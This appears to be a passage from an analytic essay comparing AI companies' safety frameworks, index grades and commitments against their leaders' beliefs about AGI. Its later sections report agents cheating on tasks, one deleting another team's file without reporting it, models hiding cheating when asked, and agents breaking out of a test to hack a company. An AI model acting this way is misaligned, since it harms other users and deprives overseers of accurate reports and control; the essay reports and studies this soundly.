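Most of the evidence so far comes from companies whose founders expected AGI soon, so it can't show what they would have done without that expectation. Companies whose leaders doubted that AGI was near offer a rough comparison. If these companies set up similar safety teams and made similar promises, the belief probably explains little about how the founders approached safety, but if they neglected safety or worked on different dangers, it may explain a good deal.

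### What the sceptics doubted

Leaders who play down AGI have different doubts about it. Yann LeCun, who became head of Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and later chief AI scientist of its parent company, Meta, expected machines to match people eventually. But he thought that language models would not reach that level, that the work would take much longer than his rivals claimed, and that fears of an AI takeover were absurd. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, has said he doesn't believe in AGI and has compared the idea to religion.

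Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer, runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. In 2023 he argued that talk of doomsday was distracting people from harm that AI was already doing. That argument concerns priorities, and is compatible with expecting AGI soon. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, was more direct, saying in 2025 that he saw almost no chance of current technology leading to AGI.

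Microsoft is harder to classify because its leaders said little about AGI before 2023 except in connection with OpenAI. The AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI doesn't show that they expected AGI.

### Responsible AI

These companies worked on the dangers of AI mostly under the name of responsible AI, which means managing present harms such as bias, privacy loss and misuse. Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and wrote company-wide rules for its products. IBM set up an AI ethics board and released free software for finding bias in models. Meta had a Responsible AI team that worked on similar problems.

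In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, citing concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling. The decision probably cost IBM little revenue, but it shows that a company can give up a product for ethical reasons unrelated to AGI.

Responsible AI and AGI safety developed largely separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety researchers try to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to judge how much each paper engaged with the other field's ideas. The model classed 95.4% as not engaging. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 attacked the other field.

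An ethics specialist at IBM and an alignment researcher at OpenAI may therefore both call their work "safety" yet have read almost none of the same papers. Comparing the number of safety staff at each company would not show this difference.

Cohere's safety framework shows the difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Cohere had explicitly excluded the danger of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, because it considered studies of such dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Yet Cohere scored best of twelve companies on ranking risks by likelihood and severity, because it rated different harms from low to very high.

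Cohere's standard of evidence is reasonable for a company that expects AI to change slowly. Someone who expects AGI within three years has to prepare before the research literature matures. Cohere's longer timelines plausibly led to its different safety practices, though its models were also less capable, so it had less reason to worry about them.

Microsoft was better at routine risk management. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to make named senior executives responsible for particular risks, and it scored highest on internal audit. It scored 25% on governance overall, about twice Google DeepMind's 12%, but only 7% on identifying risks, compared with DeepMind's 22%. A company that has long managed software security and legal compliance can apply the same procedures to AI, but it can't use them to work out which new dangers to look for.

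Responsible AI teams at Microsoft and Meta were no safer from cuts than OpenAI's safety teams. In early 2023, while Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its products, it laid off a team that worked on ethics in product design, though it kept its Office of Responsible AI. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. The timing suggests that a profitable new product can displace safety work whether or not that work concerns AGI. This slightly weakens the explanation based on a race to AGI, since ordinary competition seems to have been enough.

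### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk expects AI to surpass people soon and fears that it could kill everyone, so he has as much reason as any founder to want urgent safety work. But the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and a panel of outside experts grade companies, found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at his company xAI and gave it a failing grade overall.

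xAI did publish a framework in August 2025, and parts of it were good. It was one of only two companies to describe in detail how people might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and Stelling and colleagues call its account of biological and chemical weapons the best in the industry. But xAI scored 5% for its plans to reduce such risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. Its leaders could describe the danger, yet the company had written down very little that it would do about it.

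xAI also broke or loosened some of its promises. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report on its safety tests that it had promised. A draft of its framework from that February had contained specific limits on what a model could do before xAI would add safeguards, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking ability. When xAI published the final framework a month after the release, the limits were gone.

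xAI has done no better on present harms. The Future of Life Institute reports that Grok generated sexual images of children on a large scale and that people used it to make nude pictures of others, including minors. The institute also found no procedure at xAI for deciding what to do with a model that crosses one of the company's remaining thresholds. Musk's founding argument was that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around, and someone who believes that might see less need for other safeguards. That would help explain xAI's record, but it would also mean that fear of AGI leads people to do safety work only if they hold a certain theory of how to make AGI safe.

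DeepSeek is a different kind of exception. Its founder, the Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, set it up in 2023 to pursue AGI, and a year later he said AGI might take two, five or ten years. He has said much less than Musk about the danger. DeepSeek has published a lot about how its models work, but no safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it did not sign the promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It has signed Chinese industry commitments, including ones on emergency procedures and clear responsibility for accidents.

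Some companies may also do safety work that they do not disclose. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had more than ten technical staff working on immediate product safety and an unpublished strategy for the dangers of AGI. DeepSeek did not answer the survey. A Chinese company that expects its government to set the rules may see little reason to write its own for foreign readers.

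DeepSeek fits the argument that people treat safety as urgent only if they think AGI is both near and dangerous. xAI doesn't fit it, since Musk has said for years that AGI is both. A founder's belief may affect a company only when something else supports it, such as colleagues who insist on acting on it. OpenAI had such colleagues in 2018, when staff at Musk's farewell meeting objected to his plan to race.

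### Meta's turn to superintelligence

Because companies differ in many ways, it helps to follow one company as its leaders' stated beliefs change. In the summer of 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Personal Superintelligence*. LeCun left later that year to start his own company.

The change was less sudden than it looks, because Zuckerberg had already said in January 2024, while LeCun was still his chief AI scientist, that Meta aimed to build general intelligence. Zuckerberg controlled the budget, so the company may have been following his expectations for some time.

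Zuckerberg's public position on safety did change. In 2024 he argued that releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify made them safer, because outsiders could find faults and no company could monopolise the technology. In the 2025 essay he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta's safety framework makes a closer comparison possible, since the company published one version before the reorganisation and another in April 2026:

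- *Dangers covered.* Meta originally concentrated on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons. It has since added loss of control, with two scenarios in which important control mechanisms fail. It also names AI that copies itself or acquires resources without permission, though it makes no binding promise to test for these.
- *Stopping development.* In the first version, a model that reached the most dangerous level triggered an instruction to "Stop". In the second, Meta can "Develop with Mitigations".
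- *Releasing a model.* For the level below, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".
- *Behaviour.* Meta now promises to publish a description of how it wants its models to behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion.

Meta therefore paid more attention to the dangers particular to AGI after it set out to build superintelligence, but also gave itself more freedom to continue when it found them. This fits both the view that expecting AGI makes companies more cautious and the view that it makes them race. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their promises to pause over roughly the same period, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it. Meta's loosening may therefore have had little to do with its pursuit of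 superintelligence.

New laws may explain some of the additions. California now requires large AI developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own rules. A company that faces such fines has reason to write more about the dangers that regulators mention and to avoid absolute promises it might later break. Meta's internal drafts could help separate the effect of these laws from that of belief by showing when the two changes appeared and who asked for them.

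Meta's treatment of dissent still looked poor after the turn. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

### Microsoft's turn and its draft code

Microsoft changed under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who joined in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. In November 2025, he announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, soon after a new contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Fletcher and Vu Khan observe that Microsoft treats AGI as a step toward another goal.

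In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the company puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by getting round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

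Responsible AI policies in 2019 dealt with matters such as whether a system treated groups of people fairly, and rules about shutdown would have seemed out of place in them. The new code is therefore some evidence that a company's safety work depends on whether it expects AGI soon. But two months before Microsoft published it, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, so any business selling AI agents had reason to want models that stop when told, whatever it believed about AGI. It would be stronger evidence if Microsoft delayed a product because a model didn't meet the code.

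Microsoft's case also supports the selection reading, because Suleyman was interested in AGI before he joined. He had helped start a company in 2010 on the assumption that superintelligence was coming, so by hiring him Microsoft didn't need to persuade its existing managers of this.

### What companies wrote down

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, provide the most detailed comparison of frameworks. They scored each company on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks, and gave less credit for statements that used "may" than for those that used "will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

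Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. Google DeepMind and xAI, the other two labs founded to build AGI, scored 20% and 16%, so their average equaled the median. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped it write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

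Anthropic and OpenAI stand apart from nearly all the other companies in these scores, but AGI-founded labs as a group do not. Every company scored far below the 54% it would have earned by matching the best practice among its competitors on every criterion.

Three criteria came close to measuring safety culture. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each got 50% for how seriously their leaders described the risks, while Google DeepMind and Meta got 10%. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for building awareness of risk into everyday work. It interviews engineers about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got the same score for saying it might survey employees about the future of AI.

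Anthropic and G42 scored highest on letting staff speak up, at 90% each. Anthropic promised to allow anonymous reporting, protect staff from retaliation, and avoid agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

xAI's 50% is a good reason to be careful with the culture scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies keep their promises or do more than they publish. Saying that one might survey employees is cheap, and even a survey would be of little use if staff were afraid to answer honestly. NVIDIA's drills are more promising because an outsider could check whether they took place.

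### What companies could show they had done

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that sixteen companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company hired outsiders to attack its models or took steps to protect children. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and scored an answer as no if they found no adequate evidence.

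OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies building the most advanced models.

This result is much more favorable to companies with no founding interest in AGI. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all did better than average, which might be expected of large technology companies with plenty of staff to publish reports. Musk's xAI was not among the signatories, so the study provides no comparison with it.

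The companies did worst at showing how they protected model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, IBM and Cohere. Meta was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect. Wang and colleagues add that the commitment to protect weights made little sense for signatories that mostly did not develop models, and that some companies may have good reason to keep their security practices secret.

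### The newest grades

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers more kinds of evidence. The institute's staff collected material on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June, then sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the areas they knew, from A to F, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

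Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. Mistral came last of the nine companies and had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The institute wrote that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

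No company did well on existential safety, the index's term for preparing for AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The panel thought even the leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling AGI, and some members accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. On this evidence, expecting AGI led these companies to study its dangers more than others did, but not enough to satisfy people who share their worries.

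The table lists these scores alongside what the leaders believed. A dash means the study did not score the company, or scored it in a different period.

| Company | Leaders' view of AGI | Safety practice | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | near and dangerous | several safety teams; first major framework | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | near and dangerous | several safety teams, often reorganised | 33% | C |
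| Google DeepMind | near and dangerous | long-standing AGI safety team | 20% | C |
| xAI | near and dangerous | framework, but little sign of a safety team | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | possibly within a decade | no framework | – | F |
| Meta before mid-2025 | chief scientist doubtful, chief executive keen | responsible AI team until 2023; framework with a "Stop" rule | 21% | – |
| Meta since mid-2025 | building superintelligence | loss of control added, "Stop" rule removed | – | D+ |
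| Microsoft before late 2025 | little said outside its deal with OpenAI | responsible AI office; named risk owners | 18% | – |
| Microsoft since late 2025 | building superintelligence under human control | draft code on shutdown and obedience to rules | – | – |
| IBM | very unlikely with current technology | ethics board; tools for finding bias | – | – |
| Cohere | a distraction from present harms | framework that leaves out autonomous AI | 8% | – |
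| Mistral | dismissed | no framework | – | F |

The best scores all belong to companies whose leaders think AGI is near and dangerous, but xAI's leader thinks so too and his company received a failing score. So the belief may help a company reach the top of these rankings but not be enough by itself. The sample is very small, and the labs founded to build AGI are not independent of one another.

### Cheating by AI agents

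Safety work should eventually show in how models behave. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. One agent, which had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

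OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Models from NVIDIA and Z.ai that anyone can download also had some of the highest rates.

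These results appear to match the rankings of companies quite well, but they also vary widely among Google's models, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind can't have had three such different safety cultures within a few months, so much of the variation must come from how its engineers trained each model and what they trained it for.

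NVIDIA is another awkward case, because it had the best score for written risk culture but also some of the models that cheated most. Gray Swan's figures measure models, and a company with an excellent culture could still release one that cheats often, especially if it is new to training agents. A more direct sign of culture would be what staff did when they learnt, before releasing a model, how often it cheated.

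A low rate in one test may also give false reassurance. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models in Gray Swan's December table were mostly newer and the tasks were more ordinary, so the two results are compatible. But the 0.8% rate applies to particular scenarios, and nobody should expect it everywhere.

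### Size, customers, law and capability

The companies that expected AGI differ from the others in several ways that could affect safety by themselves.

Large companies can afford more safety staff and more people to write about their work. Size probably helped Microsoft and Amazon in the White House study and hurt Cohere in both comparisons that included it. It explains much less about Anthropic, which had 160 employees in 2023, a few months before it published its first framework. It also doesn't explain xAI, since Musk could have paid for a large safety team.

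Customers also influence which harms a company tries to prevent. Cohere and IBM sell mainly to businesses, which want to know whether a system will leak their data or break the law. A company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users has to think about children and people in distress. The Future of Life Institute notes that a jury finding over children's safety had cost Meta $375 million. A chief executive who was sceptical about AGI would still have to respond to these pressures, because they don't depend on it.

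Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law. This suggests that regulation doesn't explain most of the difference. But the strongest EU duties apply only to companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk, so a company with less powerful models may be exempt from many of them. The effect of law is clearer in China, where the index attributes the ratings of companies without frameworks largely to national rules.

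Capability is the hardest factor to separate from belief. A company whose models can't help anyone build a weapon has little need for elaborate safeguards against that use, so Cohere's low score may partly reflect weaker models. Founders who expected AGI bought more compute because of that belief, which made their models more capable. If greater capability creates more need for safety work, comparing only companies with equally capable models would remove part of the effect of that belief.

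None of the scorecards subtracts the danger a company creates from the precautions it takes. If a lab that expects AGI does twice as much safety work as a sceptical competitor but builds models that are three times as dangerous, it will get the better grade, even though the world will probably be less safe than if it had done neither.

### Whose concerns the scorecards reward

Sceptics can also object that companies score well for worrying about the same things as the people who designed the scorecards. Frameworks for catastrophic risk come from the AGI-founded labs, so it is no surprise if those labs write them well. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from nuclear power and aviation, which have no stake in AGI, but applied them to documents about catastrophic AI risk, so a company would get no credit for an excellent programme against bias.

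The objection applies most strongly to the Future of Life Institute's index. In describing existential safety, the institute assumes that all nine companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Under another indicator, it gives companies credit when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so the index partly measures belief itself. Using it to show that belief leads to good safety practice would be circular. Companies can also earn credit by answering the institute's own survey and by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

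Without the existential safety grades, the companies rank in the same order, except that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai. On the usual American scale, in which a B is 3 and an F is 0, Anthropic averages 2.8 over the other five areas, OpenAI about 2.3, Google DeepMind 2.1 and Meta 1.3. Mistral is still last with 0.1.

The gap is smaller in the category of current harms, which covers privacy, resistance to misuse and real incidents. Anthropic still leads with a B−, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C, are barely ahead of Alibaba and Z.ai, each with a C−. Meta gets a D−. Even this category relies heavily on standard model tests, and one of the panel's experts complained that it was not "a fully representative assessment of current harm".

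The White House commitments were broader, covering bias, privacy and children as well as hacking and weapons. OpenAI still came first, but several companies that were not founded on a belief in AGI did fairly well. This suggests that labs founded on that belief have a real advantage, but that the choice of questions exaggerates it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, though not as fast as they are deploying AI. A scorecard designed by people from that tradition might assess how a system's errors affect different groups, whether people can appeal against automated decisions, and who pays when the system does harm. Some of its criteria could overlap with those of existing scorecards, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields are concerned with transparency and weak governance. IBM might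 well score higher than OpenAI. xAI and Mistral would probably still do badly, since both already fail on current harms.
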